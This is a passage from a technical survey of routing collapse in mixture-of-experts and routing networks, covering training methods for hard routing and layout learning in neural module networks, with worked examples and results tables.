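Suppose the stronger module has a loss of 1 and the weaker module has a loss of 4. At p = 0.6, their losses fall at speeds of 2.4 and 6.4 respectively, so the weaker module catches up. At p = 0.9, the speeds are 3.6 and 1.6, so the gap grows. The turning point is p = 0.8. If the losses are equal, any p above 0.5 opens a gap, so the loop can also start from a preference in the router.

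The outcome depends on whether the router settles on one module before the weaker one improves. If both modules can fit the line perfectly, there is a limit to how high p can rise. Let r be the router's learning rate divided by the modules'. The loss ℓ₂ falls at a rate of 4(1 − p)ℓ₂, and the score s rises at a rate of at most r(1 − p)ℓ₂, which is r/4 times as fast. Since ℓ₂ can't fall by more than its starting value, s can't rise by more than r/4 times that value. If ℓ₂ starts at 9 and p at 0.5, then with equal learning rates p can't exceed 0.905. If the router learns four times as fast as the modules, the limit is 0.9999, which is collapse for practical purposes. This supports the advice to slow the router down.

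Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, proved a similar result for any number of experts and for the more common design, which blends the experts' outputs before calculating the loss. If all the experts have the same target and training can adjust their outputs freely, every expert ends up with a weight above zero. But if the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the routing can first spend a long time very close to collapse.

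The gradients above also make recovery slow. The score s changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as s. A module with a small weight q therefore gains weight at a rate proportional to q². With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, recovery from a weight of 0.1% takes about ten times as long as from 1%. With more experts, recovery can be much faster if training is also lowering the weight of the strongest other expert.

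Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a small language model with eight experts per layer, trained on news text without a balancing loss. They pushed one expert's average weight down to between 0.5% and 4% and measured how long it took to rise back above 5%. Recovery took 796 steps on average, counting experts that hadn't recovered by the end of the run as 1,024. They then repeated the training but, for one class of text, made the router's gradient the same for the suppressed expert and its strongest rival. This delayed recovery by 44 steps on average. The effect is modest, but the experiment shows that low-weight experts can recover without a balancing loss and that the difference in gradient between experts contributes to their recovery.

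None of this protects an unselected module under purely hard routing. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) found that small hard-routed networks had dead regions from which it was much harder to return to balance.

Kiselev's main model shows that collapse can occur when neither expert is better. It has two experts and ignores the quality of their answers. Each selection raises an expert's score by an amount proportional to a, scores decay at a rate γ, and a higher temperature T makes the choices more even. Balance is stable when a ≤ 2γT. Above that threshold, even the smallest difference grows until one expert dominates. With γ = T = 1 and a = 3, one expert ends up with about 93% of the inputs. It keeps its lead after the original cause has gone, and loses it only if a strong enough bias favours the other expert.

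The model is too simple to predict what larger networks do. With N experts, the threshold becomes a = NγT, so adding experts should make balanced routing more stable. But Mittal and colleagues found that collapse got worse as they added modules.

### When the shared layers adapt too

In large networks, the router and the modules usually sit on top of shared layers, which may also adapt to the favoured module. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, studied this in MOMENT, a network pre-trained on many kinds of time series. They added five small forecasting modules as experts, and a router that received the same internal representation as the experts. They measured routing entropy, which is 0 when all routing goes to one expert and 1.609 when it is split equally among the five. With the shared layers frozen, entropy averaged between 0.49 and 0.63 on three datasets.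 When they also trained some of the shared layers, it fell to 0.000 in 7 of 12 configurations and stayed below 0.55 in the rest. In one run, the collapse took about 40 steps.

Their derivation adds a shared layer h = A·x to the two-module case and lets the router read h, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)). Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two experts' losses with respect to h. A training step on A then lowers ℓ₁ by an amount proportional to

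p‖g₁‖² + (1 − p)·g₁·g₂ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)·p(1 − p)·g₁·w

Phan and colleagues keep only the first term. The shared layer then improves expert 1 at a rate of p‖g₁‖² and expert 2 at (1 − p)‖g₂‖². If the two gradients are about the same size, the representation adapts faster to the favoured expert, so the router gives that expert more weight. Freezing A breaks this loop, but the router can still collapse if one expert is better on every input.

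The mechanism is plausible, but the derivation doesn't prove it. Phan and colleagues drop the second term, which measures how much training the shared layer for one expert helps the other. To justify this, they assume that the gradients are nearly perpendicular because the experts have specialised, but they assume that the gradients are equal in size because the experts haven't specialised yet. The formula also weights the experts' losses, while the real network blends their outputs.

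The paper's fix is to let the router read the raw input, so that changes in A no longer affect the routing directly. This removes the third term. The paper says the runaway depended on that term, although the derivation had dropped it as small.

They have better evidence for a different cause, which they consider the main one. Before MOMENT processes a stretch of data, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The sequences 9, 10, 11 and 50, 100, 150 then become identical, so the router can't send calm and volatile periods to different experts. Switching off this normalisation restored entropy to between 0.66 and 1.32, even when the shared layers were being trained.

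In the new design, a router with 853 parameters reads the data before normalisation and picks two of the five experts, which still read MOMENT's representation. Entropy stayed between 0.93 and 1.57, whether or not shared layers were training. Across six datasets, three levels of freezing and three random starts, the design beat the best single forecasting module in all 54 comparisons, with errors 26% to 79% lower. Changing only the original router's input also ended the collapse. The best of 12 versions of standard remedies, such as load-balancing losses, cut the error by only 10.9%.

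When the new router received normalised data instead, its entropy stayed high but the error rose by 60% to 88%. All the experts were in use, but the router no longer had the information to choose well between them. A router that received only the mean and standard deviation was also 48% worse on average than the full router, so the full router must also use something else in the raw data.

With raw routing, freezing the shared layers changed the error by at most 13% and worked better on four of the six datasets. Adaptation to the favoured expert therefore seems to be the smaller problem once the router has the right input. The forecasts were not especially good. On the hourly ETTh1 dataset, the new design's error was 0.680, compared with 0.416 for a single linear layer trained from scratch. A later variant matched or beat the linear layer on five of the six datasets.

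### Local optimum or right answer

Rosenbaum and colleagues call collapse a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. That is true of the two-line example under hard routing, but the error never has to rise for the system to escape. Since no examples go to B, its slope could move from 5 to 2 without affecting the error, and the router could then immediately reduce the error by switching the first line to B. However, training doesn't move B's slope toward 2 unless the router explores.

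With soft routing, B always keeps some weight, so its slope slowly drifts down from 5. Once the slope is below 2.5, B beats A on the first line and the router starts to reverse. But the drift may take longer than training lasts. Many of the networks that Mittal and colleagues trained still underused some modules after 100,000 steps or more.

Whether collapse is bad depends on what a better division would gain. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that sharing one module helps early in training, when every module is poor and almost any example improves it. With little data, sharing can remain the better choice. Suppose the two lines have slopes of 1.55 and 1.45, and the answers have random noise with variance 1. Separate modules trained on n examples each have an extra error of about 1/n from the noise. A shared module learns from 2n examples, so the noise adds only 1/(2n), but its slope is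 wrong by 0.05 on both lines, which adds 0.0025. The shared module is better when each line has fewer than 200 examples.

The size of the modules matters too. Kiselev trained two experts to recognise handwritten digits and gave each only four hidden units. Without a balancing loss, a growing bias towards one expert made the load less even and reduced accuracy. When the experts were wide enough, a single expert could do the whole task, and collapse hardly affected accuracy.

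Rosenbaum and colleagues saw collapse alongside both good and bad accuracy on CIFAR-100. In one design, an extra router first sorted the images into groups. Routing collapsed within ten passes over the data with nearly every training method, yet accuracy matched that of a network without routing. A second design had a separate router for each layer and used no task labels. Even its collapsed networks were less accurate than a network without routing, and accuracy stayed about 30% below that of routing networks that used the labels. A fully collapsed network is in effect monolithic, so collapse alone can't explain the lower accuracy. The unstable early phase of training is a more likely cause.

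## How the router is trained and what it sees

The original routing network from 2017 used task labels and trained well, whereas the 2019 networks that trained so badly on CIFAR-100 had no task labels. In the 2017 network, Rosenbaum and colleagues gave each task its own routing agent, which chose modules without looking at the image. The agent for telling kinds of fish apart, for example, had a table that listed a probability for every module at each routing step. All fish pictures therefore followed the same probabilities, and they took much the same path once training had settled those probabilities.

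*Dynamic Composition of Functions for Modular Learning* (Rosenbaum, 2020) describes the experiments in detail. The network had four shared layers that extracted features from the image, followed by three routed layers. Each routed layer had one module per task, so on CIFAR-100 there were 20 modules per layer and 20³ = 8,000 possible paths. Besides the reward of ±1 for the final answer, an agent could earn a small "collaboration reward" for choosing modules that many recent examples had used. This should have encouraged tasks to share modules, but setting the collaboration reward to zero worked best on two of the three datasets.

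Besides training faster, the routing network was more accurate than cross-stitch networks on all three datasets. It also beat networks with a fixed division, in which each task has some layers of its own and shares the rest.

| Dataset | Tasks | Lead over cross-stitch | Lead over best fixed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20, each with five related classes | 7% | 11% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 10, each with five random classes | 2% | 6% |
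| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10, each one digit against the rest | 9% | 3% |

The lead over cross-stitch networks on MNIST means little. Those networks trained poorly without a pre-training step, which the experimenters left out, and a network that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time.

Rosenbaum and colleagues also tried a single router for all the tasks, a small network that read the current state, the step number and the task label. At each step, it often ended up sending every task to the same one or two modules. The router had the task label, so missing information can't explain this collapse. Rosenbaum suggests that separate agents are safer because each learns on its own what works for its task, which makes them less sensitive to a bias towards one or two modules. However, the single router also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference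 mattered. A soft-routing version did worst of the five designs they compared.

### Ways to train a hard choice

A router that makes hard choices needs a training signal other than the ordinary gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest method, draws a module at random according to the router's probabilities. If the reward r is higher than a typical reward b, the method makes that choice more likely, and otherwise less likely. With two modules and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of module 1, the score s changes by

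η(r − b)(1 − p) if the router picked module 1

−η(r − b)p if it picked module 2

where η is the learning rate. If the modules earn r₁ and r₂ on average, the average change is η·p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). This contains the same factor p(1 − p) that slows recovery under soft routing. Suppose module 1 is right 60% of the time and module 2 is right 80% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.6. At p = 0.9, the score moves towards the better module at a rate of 0.036η per example. At p = 0.99 the rate is only 0.004η. REINFORCE explores by sampling, so it explores a lot when the probabilities are nearly equal and hardly at all when one is close to 1. Methods like this, which adjust the probabilities directly, are known as policy gradient methods.

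Q-learning instead estimates the reward, Q(h, a), that choosing module a in state h will bring. For the last step, training moves Q(h, a) towards the reward the network received, and for earlier steps, towards the highest estimate for the next state. The router usually picks the module with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. In the example above, it switches to module 2 as soon as that module has the higher estimate, however rarely it chose it before. However, estimates for rarely tried modules go out of date.

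Advantage learning addresses that weakness by splitting the estimate into two parts:

Q(h, a) = V(h) + A(h, a)

V(h) is the average reward in state h, and the advantage A(h, a) is how much better or worse than average module a does. Suppose all modules improve from 20% to 60% accuracy on some kind of input while the router uses only module 1. Q-learning raises its estimate for module 1 from −0.6 to 0.2 and leaves module 2 at −0.6. Advantage learning can credit the increase to V(h), which raises the estimate for module 2 as well. Advantage learning explores in the same way as Q-learning.

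The agents in the 2017 paper used the weighted policy learner, a policy gradient method for agents that learn at the same time and keep changing each other's rewards. It compares the reward with a running average and changes the probability p of the chosen module in proportion to the difference. In Rosenbaum's dissertation, the method multiplies increases by p and decreases by 1 − p, so a module with a probability of 0.9 gains nine times as much from the same good result as a module with a probability of 0.1. Swapping the factors would give the less probable module the larger gain and so work against collapse. The 2017 paper is inconsistent about which factor applies to increases and which to decreases, so its results for this method are hard to interpret.

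Two other methods replace the reward with an approximate gradient of the network's error. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the router's scores for exploration, then divides the scores by a temperature and turns them into weights. At low temperatures nearly all the weight goes to one module, but the weights still change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the router. RELAX samples a module as REINFORCE does, but trains an extra network to predict and cancel part of the randomness in the gradient estimate.

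In 2019, Rosenbaum and colleagues tested the accuracy of these gradients on small random problems where they could calculate the true gradient. Gumbel-softmax varied much less from sample to sample than REINFORCE, but its average squared error was larger because it is biased. RELAX also varied little when there were many choices, yet had the largest error. They note that the test may have been unfair to RELAX, whose extra network needs time to train.

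### Results with task labels

Rosenbaum and colleagues then compared the training methods on CIFAR-100 and on the Stanford Corpus of Implicatives, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs that *Recursive Routing Networks* (Cases, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) introduced. The network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Ann managed to leave" implies that Ann left, and "Ann didn't manage to leave" contradicts it. "Wasted the chance to" reverses both inferences. Linguists call such a pattern of inferences a signature, and the signatures served as task labels.

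With labels, the value-based methods (Q-learning and advantage learning) beat the policy gradient methods on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the gap widened with more routed layers. The weighted policy learner was the best of the policy gradient methods. Gumbel-softmax and RELAX did about as well as REINFORCE. On the sentence pairs, Q-learning and advantage learning improved at the same slow rate for 20 passes over the data. Then advantage learning improved quickly, and Q-learning followed about 20 passes later.

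The proposed explanation is that exploration disrupts the modules. Suppose two modules are about equally good for a task. A policy gradient router splits the task's examples between them, so training on that task keeps interfering with what each module has learned from other tasks. Q-learning sends nearly all the examples to the module with the slightly higher estimated value. With two modules and ε = 0.1, the other module gets only 5% of them.

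To test this, Rosenbaum and colleagues changed REINFORCE so that it often took its best choice instead of sampling one, and corrected the updates for the change in sampling. It then behaved more like a value-based method. Q-learning's exploration rate was above 0.4 for the first five passes, so less exploration alone can't explain the difference. They concluded that consistency in the choices made without exploration matters more.

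The ranking of methods is not settled. In 2017, the weighted policy learner consistently beat both Q-learning and REINFORCE. Rosenbaum and colleagues also did no extensive tuning for their 2019 comparison, and they described most of its results as qualitative.

The simple reward of ±1 worked clearly better than the network's negative loss, even though the loss contains more information. One likely reason is that the loss gives too much weight to unusual examples. If the network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.001, the usual classification loss is 6.9, about as much as for ten examples combined when that probability is 0.5. The router may then change its choices to suit one odd example. The loss may also make the differences between modules so small that minor updates keep changing which one ranks highest.

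Plain gradient descent beat more sophisticated optimisers, some of which failed completely. Many of those optimisers keep a running record of past gradients for each parameter. With momentum, for instance, about nine tenths of each step typically comes from earlier gradients. In a routing network, those gradients may come from examples that reached the module by a different path. If module 3 has been receiving module 1's output and now receives module 2's, the old gradients can push its parameters in the wrong direction.

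Two other ideas did not help. Training modules less on paths that included exploratory choices had little effect on accuracy. Training the modules on one part of the data and the router on the rest lowered both accuracy and the variety of the router's choices.

### Results without task labels

For the case without labels, Rosenbaum and colleagues first used a single router that read the current state and could apply any number of modules. It did no better than chance on either dataset. On the sentence pairs its accuracy was 0%, where guessing would give 33%, because the network kept choosing a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons.

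Such a router has to handle very different inputs, from the original features at the first step to the outputs of various modules later on. Its decisions also change those inputs, and a single update can affect every step. If it has been building three-step paths from modules 1 and 2 and then replaces module 2 with module 3, seven of the eight available paths are new.

Simplifying the router's job helped somewhat. With a fixed number of steps on CIFAR-100, the value-based methods began to learn, while RELAX became stable only by collapsing completely. With a separate router for each layer, Q-learning and advantage learning made progress and kept using a variety of modules. Most policy gradient methods collapsed, and the weighted policy learner and Gumbel-softmax hardly learned anything. Accuracy with this design stayed about 30% below that of networks with labels.

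Some of that gap may not come from better module choices. A label that identifies an image as a fish leaves only five possible answers, and a network with a separate path for fish can use that information directly. A fairer test would give the label to the final layer of both networks but to only one of the routers.

The design that first sorted images into groups used a dispatcher, an extra router that looks at each image once and assigns it to one of several sub-routers. Each sub-router then follows a table, as the 2017 agents did, and ignores the network's changing internal states. This removed most of the instability, but only the weighted policy learner and advantage learning avoided complete collapse. Simplifying the routing decision can therefore stabilise training without encouraging the router to divide work among the modules.

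### The flexibility dilemma

Even a stable router can divide the examples too coarsely, which leads to collapse, or too finely, which leads to overfitting. Rosenbaum's dissertation identifies this flexibility dilemma with the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where simple models miss real patterns and flexible ones fit accidents of the data. Routing makes the dilemma worse because each of the many possible paths is itself a model.

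A numerical example shows the size of both errors. Suppose 6,000 examples follow y = w·x plus random noise with variance 1, where x is always 1 or −1 and the correct slope w depends on a second feature and varies evenly between 1 and 2. The router divides the range of that feature into K equal parts and assigns each part a module that learns a single slope. Because w still varies within each part, using a single slope adds 1/(12K²) to the mean squared error. Each module has only 6000/K examples to learn from, so noise in those examples adds about K/6000.

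| Number of parts K | Error from sharing a slope | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (collapse) | 0.0833 | 0.0002 | 0.0835 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 |

Dividing the examples into ten parts works best here, and dividing them into a thousand is twice as bad as collapse. The best number of parts, K, grows with the cube root of the number of examples, so 20 parts would be best with eight times as much data. Training error can't be used to choose K because it keeps falling as the router divides the examples further.

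Rosenbaum and colleagues saw the overfitting side of the dilemma when they trained a network with a dispatcher and routed final layers on the sentence pairs. This network and an ordinary one both got more than 99.5% of the training examples right, but the routed one was about 10% less accurate on new examples.

Task labels limit this freedom because every example with the same label has to follow the same policy. In the 2019 paper, Rosenbaum and colleagues credited the labels for the lack of overfitting in earlier work. Yet some networks in the dissertation overfitted despite having labels. They come from experiments by Cases and colleagues, who routed different parts of several language networks. Besides the implicatives corpus, they used MultiNLI, a larger dataset of sentence pairs from five genres, with the genre as the label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

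| Network and routed part | MultiNLI, unrouted | MultiNLI, routed | Implicatives, unrouted | Implicatives, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, word layer | 61.9 | 64.4 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| Recurrent, final classifier | 66.5 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Recurrent, input layer | 66.5 | 47.8 | 67.0 | 53.3 |
| Pre-trained transformer, attention layers | 76.1 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 87.9 |

Routing greatly improved the weakest network, which adds up the vectors for the words in a sentence. The unrouted version also received the label, as an extra word at the start of the sentence, and making it larger didn't help, so the gain didn't come from the label alone or the number of parameters. Routing the input layer of the recurrent network made it much worse, which Rosenbaum attributes to overfitting because training accuracy was again above 99.5%.

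The transformer, the strongest network, gained almost nothing. Its modules started as nearly identical copies of pre-trained layers, so it is unclear whether the task had no distinct parts to divide among them or the copies never became different enough.

The paths of the word-vector network suggest that its modules specialised. Government reports, travel guides and articles from the magazine *Slate* shared many modules, while fiction and transcribed telephone conversations mostly used others. Signatures with similar meanings also took similar paths. Interference seems to have been the problem in some of the unrouted networks. They learned to handle "take a vow" early in training, but got worse at it as they trained on more examples of "take a chance", which looks similar but has a different signature.

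### Diversity rewards and curricula

The most direct remedy for collapse is to reward the router for using different modules. Cases and colleagues did this by reversing the sign of the 2017 collaboration reward. A router that makes t choices receives an additional reward of

(α/t)·C(a)

for choosing module a, where C(a) is the fraction of recent examples that used it. A positive α encourages sharing, and a negative α encourages diversity. With α = −0.3 and three steps, a module used on 60% of examples costs the router 0.06, and one used on 10% costs 0.01. These amounts are small compared with the reward of ±1 for the answer, so they mainly affect choices between modules of similar quality.

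When Rosenbaum and colleagues varied α in 2019, it made no visible difference on CIFAR-100. On the implicatives, negative values made the network learn much faster but changed its final accuracy little, if at all. The selection entropy didn't change, so the reward didn't work as its designers intended. The researchers speculate that it reduced interference, which is probably greater in the language network because its internal representations are smaller. Both tests used task labels, so they don't show whether the reward would prevent collapse in networks without labels, where the problem is worst.

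Another option is to train the parts at different times. Cases and colleagues wanted a network that needed labels only during training, so they added a dispatcher that chose a path from the sentence. Training the dispatcher together with the rest of the network was unstable, but training worked when they trained the rest first and then taught the dispatcher using rewards for correct answers. On the implicatives, accuracy was 75.6%, slightly higher than the 75.0% with the true labels.

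The dispatcher helped more when the test sentences had signatures missing from the training data, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 71.1%. A table has no trained row for a new signature, but a dispatcher can treat the sentence like one from the training data.

The same network also got 75.4% of nested sentences right, such as "John managed to remember to get the keys", compared with 57.7% for the unrouted recurrent network. All the networks in this comparison had extra training on nested sentences. Rosenbaum presents the result as evidence that routing can recombine old solutions to solve new problems, but it doesn't show that the routed network could combine its modules correctly without that training.

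A curriculum stabilises training by presenting easy examples first. Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*, trained a routing network on arithmetic in five languages. It might receive a calculation in Pig Latin and have to give the last digit of the result in Spanish. Some modules replaced three neighbouring symbols with one, such as "4 × 7" with "8" (the last digit of 28). Others translated every symbol in the expression. The router chose a module at each step and, for modules that replaced symbols, also chose where in the expression to apply them. Only the router was given the target language, so the modules had to learn operations useful for many tasks.

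Training covered 20 of the 25 pairs of languages, starting with expressions of two numbers and gradually increasing to five. The network then solved ten-number expressions in the other five pairs much better than a monolithic recurrent network did, even one trained on ten times as much data. On expressions with 100 numbers, the modular network was right about 60% of the time.

A version of the routing network that trained on all lengths from the start did worse, while the monolithic network gained nothing from the curriculum. This suggests that the curriculum solved a problem specific to routing. Short expressions require few routing decisions, so a correct answer is good evidence that the router picked useful modules. The router can then reuse those modules for longer expressions. However, the routing network began to perform well on the new problems only a million training steps after the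 last of the data had been added.

Chang and colleagues trained the modules with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, and the router with a policy gradient method called proximal policy optimisation. Their success shows that neither choice always makes routing fail, despite the results on CIFAR-100. But they also helped the network a lot by deciding in advance which modules would combine symbols and which would translate, and their data had a natural order of difficulty, which most datasets lack. They described the joint training as tricky to tune, and considered it a major challenge to find the right division of work between modules without a curriculum or such constraints.

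A second experiment used digits that had been shifted, rotated or resized. The network had to undo these changes so that a pre-trained classifier could recognise the digit. All the modules initially left the image unchanged, and only the router's random choices made them diverge. Of the twelve modules that could learn to shift the image, at least two learned to shift it up and two to shift it down, so training produced duplicate modules as well as specialised ones. The network was less accurate than two monolithic alternatives on familiar combinations of changes, but more than three times as accurate on longer ones.

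### Later work on learned task routing

Later researchers disagreed about whether the problem was the training signal or the router's input. In *Gumbel-Matrix Routing for Flexible Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Maziarz, Gesmundo and colleagues acknowledged that routing networks are notoriously hard to train, but they kept task labels and used Gumbel-softmax to learn which tasks should share each group of parameters. Gumbel-softmax was one of the methods that had done poorly in the 2019 comparison.

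Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, blamed the training signal. They noted that networks with learned routing often do worse than both monolithic networks of the same size and networks with simple fixed routing rules. Their hypothesis was that methods such as REINFORCE estimate the gradient of a hard choice too poorly, so they eliminated the choice. Let f(x; wᵢ) be the output of module i with parameters wᵢ. Ordinary soft routing runs every module and computes Σ pᵢ·f(x; wᵢ). Their method averages the parameters first and runs the resulting module once:

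y = f(x; Σ pᵢwᵢ)

The two formulas give the same result if each module only multiplies its input by a number, but they usually differ otherwise. Suppose two modules compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, −2x) and have equal weights. For x = 1, soft routing gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while the merged module gives 0 because the slopes 2 and −2 average to 0. Merging takes about as much computation as running one module, and ordinary gradient descent can train the router.

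Networks trained this way outperformed those that learned hard routing, and even those that routed by labels. Their modules also specialised considerably. This is evidence against the 2019 view that a router needs outside structure to perform at its best. But it doesn't prove that poor gradient estimates were the cause, because merging also removes random exploration, which Rosenbaum and colleagues had blamed. The feedback loop also remains possible, since each module's gradient is still proportional to its weight pᵢ.

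The router's input became an issue again in language models, whose routers usually choose experts one token at a time. Li, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue in *Glider* that such routers neglect the meaning of the task as a whole, so they added a second router that chooses experts according to the overall instruction. Yet token-level routing carries some information about the task. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) identified a task's category with high accuracy from the pattern of experts a model used. Different tasks tend to contain different words, though, so a router that responded only to individual words could also produce recognisable patterns.

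## Learning the layout of neural module networks

A routing network applies its modules one after another, so the router only has to learn which module comes next. A neural module network can also run modules side by side and merge their outputs, which gives it another way to fail. It seldom leaves a module unused, but more often learns a layout that works only for familiar questions, or modules without clearly distinct roles. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) studied both of these more common problems using questions so simple that the right structure is obvious.

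### One question, two layouts

To answer the question "Is A left of B?" about a picture of scattered letters and digits, the network first uses shared layers to turn the picture into a grid of features, h. It then runs three modules, and a small classifier turns the last module's output into yes or no. The layout specifies how the modules connect, and the parametrization specifies which words of the question condition each module.

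In a tree layout, two modules process the picture separately and a third combines their outputs:

s₁ = f(A; h)

s₂ = f(B; h)

s₃ = f(left of; s₁, s₂)

In a chain layout, each module passes its output to the next:

s₁ = f(A; h)

s₂ = f(B; s₁)

s₃ = f(left of; s₂)

Both cases use the same parametrization, which gives each module one word. More generally, module k can receive a weighted mix of the words, γ_k = Σ α_{k,i}·e_i, where e_i is the vector for word i and the weights α_{k,i} sum to one.

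Bahdanau and colleagues tried two types of module. In the Residual type, the word supplies all the weights, so each word in effect has its own module. In the Find type, all words share most of the weights, and the word only scales the signals inside the module.

### The SQOOP dataset

Their dataset, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), has 36 objects (the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9) and four relations (left of, right of, above and below). That allows 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Each picture contains five objects in random places. Even when the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the picture contains both A and B, A is left of some other object, and some other object is left of B. A network therefore can't find the answer by checking only one of the two objects.

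The experimenters control how many pairs the network sees in training. For each left-hand object, they draw k right-hand partners at random, train on those pairs with all four relations, and test on the remaining pairs. The hardest split, k = 1, has 144 training questions and 4,896 test questions. Every training set has about a million examples, so each training question on this split comes with almost 7,000 pictures, and errors on the test questions can't be due to a shortage of pictures. Every word occurs in training, but because the partners are random, on average about 13 of the 36 objects never appear on the right-hand side.

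With the tree layout, both types of module answered the test questions almost perfectly, even on the hardest split. With the chain layout, they did barely better than guessing on that split and still failed badly with 18 partners per object. Chains did well when the training set covered every pair, so they have enough capacity for the task. When five chain networks were trained on the hardest split, their answers to the test questions differed from one another almost as much as random guesses would, so the networks had not all learned the same wrong rule.

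The tree may do better because its module for B receives the picture whether B is the first or the second object, so what it learns from "B left of G" carries over to "A left of B". In the chain, the module for the second object receives the output of the first object's module. If B has only ever followed A in training, B's module has never been trained on the kind of input it receives for "Is C left of B?" Bahdanau and colleagues also tried a chain in which every module received the picture as a second input. It did much better than the plain chain, but still far worse than the tree.

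They compared these networks with four generic models that have no layout to choose. Two did not master the task on any split. The other two, FiLM and MAC, had error rates below 1% when training covered every pair. FiLM processes the picture in a stack of layers and uses the whole question to scale and shift the layers' signals. On the hardest split, it got 34.7% of the test questions wrong. MAC repeats a reasoning step 12 times, weighting the words differently each time, and its average error was 13.7%.

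The MAC runs varied widely around that average, and 3 of the 15 had an error of only about 0.5%. In these successful runs, one step concentrated on the word for the first object and another on the word for the second. A generic network can therefore learn the right division of labour, but training doesn't reliably produce it.

### Learning the layout

To see whether training could find the tree layout, Bahdanau and colleagues had the network run both layouts and average their answers, with weight p on the tree and 1 − p on the chain. Training adjusted p along with the modules. The table shows the error on new questions after 200,000 steps, averaged over five runs, with the final value of p in brackets.

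| Module type and partners per object | p starts at 10% | p starts at 50% | p starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, one partner | 31.9% (8%) | 1.6% (56%) | 0.16% (96%) |
| Residual, 18 partners | 4.0% (59%) | 0.19% (99%) | 0.12% (100%) |
| Find, one partner | 47.5% (0%) | 0.78% (94%) | 0.41% (100%) |
| Find, 18 partners | 5.1% (2%) | 0.17% (100%) | 0.11% (100%) |

When the tree layout started with a probability of 10%, the networks almost never converged to it. The exception was the Residual type with 18 partners, which converged to the tree in three of five runs. Longer questions have so many possible layouts that the right one would start with a probability far below 10%.

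The gradient shows why the training data don't correct a bad start. Let a_T and a_C be the probabilities that the tree and the chain give to the right answer, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s. Training minimises −log(p·a_T + (1 − p)·a_C), so it pushes s upwards at a rate of

p(1 − p)(a_T − a_C) / (p·a_T + (1 − p)·a_C)

This is zero whenever the two layouts fit the training question equally well. On the hardest split, a chain can fit all 144 training questions, and once it does, the push towards the tree disappears. If p is 0.5, a question to which the tree gives a probability of 0.99 and the chain 0.6 would push s almost 50 times harder than one to which they give 0.99 and 0.98. But such questions are in the test set, so they can't influence training.

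The choice of layout therefore depends on the early phase, when one layout may still fit better than the other. Both layouts use the same modules, so with p at 10%, the modules mostly learn to work in a chain, and the tree has no chance to fit better. With 18 partners, a chain presumably has more difficulty fitting all 2,592 training questions. That would explain why the Residual networks that started at 50% moved to the tree with 18 partners but did not settle on either layout with one.

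The undecided networks had an error of only 1.6% because they gave the tree layout slightly more weight than the chain. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. If both are fully confident and disagree, the network gives the answer of the layout with the larger weight, so a 56% weight on the tree is enough for its answer to be chosen every time. The test loss, which also takes confidence into account, was nine times as high as for networks that started with a 90% weight on the tree.

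### Learning which words reach which module

In a second experiment, the layout was always the tree, but the network had to learn the parametrization. Each of its three Find modules started with random weights on the three words. With one partner per object, the average error was 27.2%. It fell to 2.8% with two partners and to 0.16% with 18. The 2.8% average comes from nine almost perfect runs and one with an error of 26%. MAC had a lower average error with one partner, but with two its error was still 9.2%, and only one run in ten succeeded.

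Bahdanau and colleagues measured how cleanly the first two modules divided the two object words. They ignored the weight on the relation word, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, and defined

κ = min over objects of (max over modules of the weight on that object)

Suppose that after rescaling, module 1 has weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and module 2 has 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B. The highest weight on A is 0.8 and the highest on B is 0.7, so κ is 0.7. A perfect division scores 1, and two modules that each weight both objects equally score 0.5. If both modules ignore B, κ is 0.

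On the hardest split, the networks that generalised well had a high κ. If A occurs on the left only with B, a module that mixes the two words can learn to recognise that pair without causing errors on the training questions. When each left-hand word had two partners, many networks generalised well at a κ of about 0.6, close to an even blend. A little more variety in the data can therefore make up for modules that mix the two words. Bahdanau and colleagues took this to suggest that modular networks may need only weak guidance towards the right solution, but they also concluded that replacing hand-built parts with learnable ones is often not enough.

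### How many layout labels earlier systems needed

In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) introduced the method of learning weights over the words. Their system reads a question and generates a layout as a sequence of modules. Because the choice of layout is discrete, they trained the layout predictor with a policy gradient method. They tested the system on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about rendered scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres. The questions can require long chains of reasoning, and each comes with a program that lists the steps. The researchers used these programs to derive an expert layout for each question.

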